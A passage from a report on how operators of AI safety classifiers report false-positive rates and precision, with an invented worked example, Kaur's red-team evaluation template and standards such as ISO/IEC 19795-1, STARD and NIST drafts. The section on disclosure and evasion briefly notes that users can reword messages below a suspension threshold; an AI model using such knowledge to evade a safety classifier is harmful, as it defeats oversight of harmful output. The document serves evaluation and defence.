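8. The labeling procedure and its error rate. This includes who labeled the cases, whether they could see the score, how they settled disagreements, and how often they were wrong on cases with known answers.
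9. The base rate assumed, along with recall. Without them, nobody can work out how precision would change on a platform where harm is rarer.
10. The dates of the traffic, the version of the classifier and the version of the written policy.

### A completed example

The table shows these items for the ten-million-conversation example. All the numbers are invented. The classifier ran in shadow deployment, so the actions listed are those the operator plans to take.

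| Item | Scores of 0.99 and above | Scores from 0.5 up to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Suspend the account until an investigator decides | Block the reply |
| Unit | Conversation | Conversation |
| Threshold | 0.99, fixed on September 21 using August traffic | 0.5, fixed on the same day using the same traffic |
| Conversations scored | 10,000,000, from 1 million accounts | The same |
| Flags | 150 | 9,940 |
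| Flags reviewed | 150 | 500, chosen at random |
| Reviewed flags judged harmless | 100 | 498 |
| False flags in the whole band | 100 | About 9,900 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 83 | At most 4,100 |
| Clusters | 47 causes, the largest with 20 false flags | 4,100 accounts; an average flag shares its account with 11 others |
| False-positive rate per 100,000 | 1.0 | 99 |
| Upper bound, independent errors | 1.2 | 101 |
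| Upper bound, clustered errors | 1.5 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 67% | 99.6% |
| Upper bound, independent errors | 73% | 99.9% |
| Upper bound, clustered errors | About 80% | Not calculated, because the sample held only two harmful flags |
| Source of harmless cases | All consumer chats; business customers excluded | The same |
| Labeling | Two reviewers, blind to the score and to each other; an expert settles disagreements | The same |
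| Labeling error on planted cases | Confirmed 3 of 150 harmless ones, rejected 1 of 50 harmful ones | The same |
| Assumed base rate | 1 in 100,000 | The same |
| Recall | 50% | 40% |
| Dates and versions | October 5 to November 1, 2026; classifier 3.2; policy of September 1 | The same |

All the upper bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence. To get the false-positive rate for the top band, reviewers only had to read its 150 flags. The rate's denominator is the number of harmless conversations, which is the total of ten million minus roughly 100 harmful ones. Even if that estimate of 100 were wrong by a factor of ten, the rate would barely change.

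The clustered bound depends on how the false flags divide among causes. Suppose one cause produced 20 of them, two produced 10 each, four produced 5 each, and 40 produced one each. If the causes arise independently, the variance of the total is about the sum of the squared counts per cause, which is 740. The standard deviation is 27 false flags, compared with 10 if the errors were independent. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the total of 100 gives a bound of about 145. The bound on the share of wrong flags also accounts for the 50 true flags coming from only ten offenders.

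The reviewers' errors matter less here. If their two error rates on planted cases are at their upper bounds, the true number of false flags could be about five higher or lower than 100.

The base rate has a much larger effect. Precision in the top band would be 20% if harmful conversations were half as common and 83% if they were ten times as common.

### Rewriting "over 99% accurate"

The operator in this example could truthfully advertise a classifier that is "over 99% accurate". At a threshold of 0.5 its accuracy is 99.9%, although a classifier that never flagged anything would do better. A claim about the top band that the data support would read like this:

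> In four weeks of consumer traffic in October 2026, version 3.2 gave 150 of 10 million conversations a score of 0.99 or higher. Reviewers who couldn't see the scores judged 100 of the 150 harmless. The false-positive rate was 1 in 100,000 conversations, and could be as high as 1.5 in 100,000 after allowing for errors that share a cause. We have not tested business traffic.

Most developers have less data than this. Suppose "over 99% accurate" comes from a test on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The classifier made 16 mistakes but scored no harmless prompt above 0.99. The developer can say that the classifier misjudged 16 of 2,000 prompts and that, for harmless prompts like those tested, the false-positive rate in the top band is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, ten million harmless conversations would produce 30,000 false flags in that band, so the test gives almost no support for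 using the band to suspend accounts.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, includes an invented submission that shows how to limit a claim. Its scope statement specifies the exact model version and that the test ran offline with the safety systems turned off. It also lists what is unknown, including the error rate of the model that judged the answers and the difference between test prompts and real use. A validation report for a classifier could use the same format. However, the example's main claim includes the number of prompts (2,400) but not the number of harmful answers, so a reader can't calculate a bound.

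### Kaur's template and the review of nine disclosures

The most detailed template for rare failures comes from Kaur's July 2026 paper on red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. A developer would fill in the template's 22 fields for each harm category and each model before citing an error-free test as evidence of safety.

Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, presumably the figure of four out of 328 prompts for Claude 2. None of the documents reported the dependence structure, such as the intra-cluster correlation.

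The review covered harmful outputs, so it doesn't measure how companies report false positives. All nine documents are also at least a year and a half old, but Anthropic's 2026 figures for its biology classifiers, such as an 85% reduction in fallbacks, lack counts too.

About half of Kaur's fields carry over to false positives with little change. The trial unit becomes a conversation or an account, the sample size becomes the number of harmless cases, and the event count becomes the number of false flags. Generations per prompt becomes conversations per account. The intra-cluster correlation, effective sample size and both upper bounds keep their meaning. The source of the harmless cases corresponds to Kaur's field for how far the test prompts differ from each part of real traffic. The field for consistency across rewordings could record how much a flagged conversation's score changes when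 someone paraphrases it.

Other fields need to be reinterpreted for false positives. Kaur wants developers to run their tests on a model known to be capable of the harm, because if a test can't find the harm there, finding none in another model is weak evidence. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never publish the result. The nearest equivalent here is to plant known harmless cases among the flags and see whether reviewers recognize them.

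The template also has a field for the strongest claim the sample supports. Kaur ranks claims by how much evidence they need, and the numbers also apply to false flags if errors are independent. An error-free test of 138,629 cases doubles the odds that the true rate is 1 in 200,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Multiplying those odds by 100 takes 921,028 error-free cases. If no feasible test could support a claim, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

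A validation report for a safety classifier should state the score threshold, the action, the base rate and the labelers' error rate, but the template has no fields for them.

### Existing standards

Testers of face, fingerprint and voice recognition have a standard for reporting error rates, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021). A test conforms only if its planning, execution and reporting meet the standard's requirements. The standard covers plots of error rates against the threshold and plots of false positives against false negatives. A reader can use the first kind of plot to find the false-positive rate for a score band by subtracting the rate at the band's upper edge from the rate at its lower edge.

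The standard's section on test size covers repeated attempts by the same person, and its reporting section includes performance across factors. According to the table of contents from DIN, the German standards body, an annex begins with the rule of three and the rule of 30 for independent comparisons, then covers estimates of variance. The annex is "informative", ISO's term for non-binding.

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies of medical diagnostic tests. Its 2015 version is close to what a report on a safety classifier needs. It covers the test's cut-offs and whether the researchers chose them in advance, the dates of the study, and whether the people who established the correct diagnosis knew the test result. It also includes a table of test results against correct diagnoses, confidence intervals, and the other conditions that patients without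 the disease had. For a safety classifier, the equivalent of that last item is where the harmless cases came from. STARD has no item for clusters, such as several scans from one patient.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) extends STARD to AI. The third item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is the test's intended use and how it fits into the existing workflow. For a safety classifier, this would be the action a flag triggers. Guidelines like these are recommendations (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*).

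Public guidance on AI evaluation is newer and less specific. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published three relevant documents this year, all voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a January draft with a section on analyzing and reporting results. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

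A February report, summarized in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, deals with clustering more directly. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, which is less certain, and recommends stating which one is meant and which assumptions the calculation makes. It also shows how to separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. An operator could use the same kind of model to separate variation between users from variation within one user's conversations, if the test found some errors.

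In the third NIST document, a July draft titled *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) exclude classifiers that a developer ships alongside a language model from that model's documentation, because they consider the classifiers part of a larger system. A company could still document the classifier as a separate model, but the basic template requires only the information that identifies the model, and the evaluation field is optional. A company could therefore follow the template without publishing an error rate, unless it adopted one of the stricter profiles that the draft allows.

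In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends checking automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The same check would suit a validation study that uses a language model as a labeler, although the guidance does not cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results.

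| Guidance | Results by score range | Results by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Error rate plotted against threshold | Variance estimates in a non-binding annex |
| STARD and STARD-AI | Cut-offs or result categories | No item |
| NIST's February report | Not covered | Optional statistical method |
| NIST's July documentation draft | No field in the basic template | No field in the basic template |
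| International Network's guidance | Interpretation out of scope | Interpretation out of scope |
| Kaur's template | No field | Correlation and adjusted bound |

Companies that run safety classifiers do not have to follow any of this guidance. A company that wanted to report the top band properly could combine STARD's items on cut-offs and blinding with Kaur's items on clusters.

### False-positive rate or precision

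People who defend precision argue that it shows how likely a flag is to be wrong, which is what an operator needs to know before acting on it. People who prefer the false-positive rate reply that precision varies with the base rate, so it can't be compared between platforms with different amounts of harm.

Both arguments are right, and an operator can report both rates. The two rates use the same count of false flags, so an operator that has measured precision in a band needs only the number of conversations scored to calculate the false-positive rate. If a headline has room for only one number and the action is serious, precision seems the better choice.

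People also disagree about which mistakes should count. Most of the false positives from Dobi and colleagues' labeling model were borderline material, which they argue still worsens the user experience. They count these as errors anyway, because the measurement is supposed to follow the written policy. A classifier's operator could do the same and also report how many false flags were borderline and how many were plainly harmless. This breakdown matters because a user suspended over a recipe has a stronger complaint than one suspended over a graphic threat that narrowly complied with the rules.

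### Bands, curves and sparse data

An operator can choose the edges of fixed bands to flatter the classifier. For example, if a cluster of false flags sits at 0.992, raising the top band's lower edge from 0.99 to 0.995 removes the cluster from that band. A full curve of error rates against thresholds would expose this, but it can suggest more precision than the data support, especially if software interpolates between measured points, as it did for DonkeyRail.

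The operator can set the bands before counting errors and publish the counts at several thresholds, such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. Readers can then calculate the error rate between any two thresholds. The band that triggers account closure still needs its own line, because an average over the curve doesn't give the error rate for the closed accounts.

Some bands contain so few flags that an operator may prefer to merge them with lower ones. Suppose a band has three flags in ten million conversations and all three are right. The upper bound on the share of wrong flags is 63%, which is worth publishing because "three out of three" would otherwise look like perfect precision. The same band gives strong evidence that the false-positive rate is low. Even if all three flags were wrong, the upper bound on that rate would be less than 1 in a million, assuming independent errors. Kaur points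 out that a sample of any size supports an upper bound, even if the bound is too loose to be useful.

If the classifier and policy stayed the same, pooling several months of the same band is usually better than pooling different bands. Another option is to extrapolate from lower scores. *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models*, a standard listed by Senegal's standards body, ASN, describes methods for estimating false match rates from small samples using extreme value models. An operator that uses such a model should label the result as an extrapolation and keep it separate from the counted errors.

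### Disclosure and evasion

Companies reasonably worry that detailed reports will help people avoid detection. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation can help attackers, and that the same evaluation results may be useful to both them and customers. They expect public documents to contain less than those for regulators or business partners.

Publishing a threshold on the number of matches helps evaders more than publishing a score threshold. Someone who can't see the scores gains little from knowing that a company suspends accounts at a score of 0.99, and someone who can see them can already reword a message until its score drops. But an offender could have tried to stay below Apple's published threshold of 30 matching images.

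Most of the items on the list don't carry this risk. Counts of false flags, clusters, labeling errors and dates describe harmless conversations and the people who reviewed them. Most of the sensitive information concerns missed cases, such as which languages or disguises lower recall. A company could therefore publish the error figures in full, describe the threshold as "the score at which we suspend accounts", and give its numerical value to an outside auditor. Readers couldn't check the threshold themselves, but they could still see how often suspensions would be wrong.

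*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators working with AI companies, describes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. In all four, the company receives the full findings. For a classifier that can lead to a suspension or a police report, stating only that a review took place seems too little, since the statement would be the same whether 1% or 67% of the flags were wrong. A summary could include the whole example table except the threshold.

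### The cost of review

Reviewing flags takes time, and for some harms it exposes staff to disturbing material. Amironesei and Dunietz note that documentation also takes staff time, roughly in proportion to its detail, and can delay a release, although thorough records can save work later. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling with language models cut Pinterest's costs by a factor of more than ten and the time needed by a factor of about 15, compared with human review alone.

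Cutting human review would save little in the top band. If each review takes ten minutes, two reviewers need a total of 50 hours to read the 150 flags in the example. An operator that has people check every case before acting already pays for at least half of those hours and only has to record the verdicts in a countable form. The 500 flags from the lower band would take another 167 hours. Language models could do much of that work, since a wrong label there affects an estimate about blocked replies. In the top band, a labeling model may repeat the classifier's mistakes, so an operator that wants to save money should reduce human review in the lower band first.
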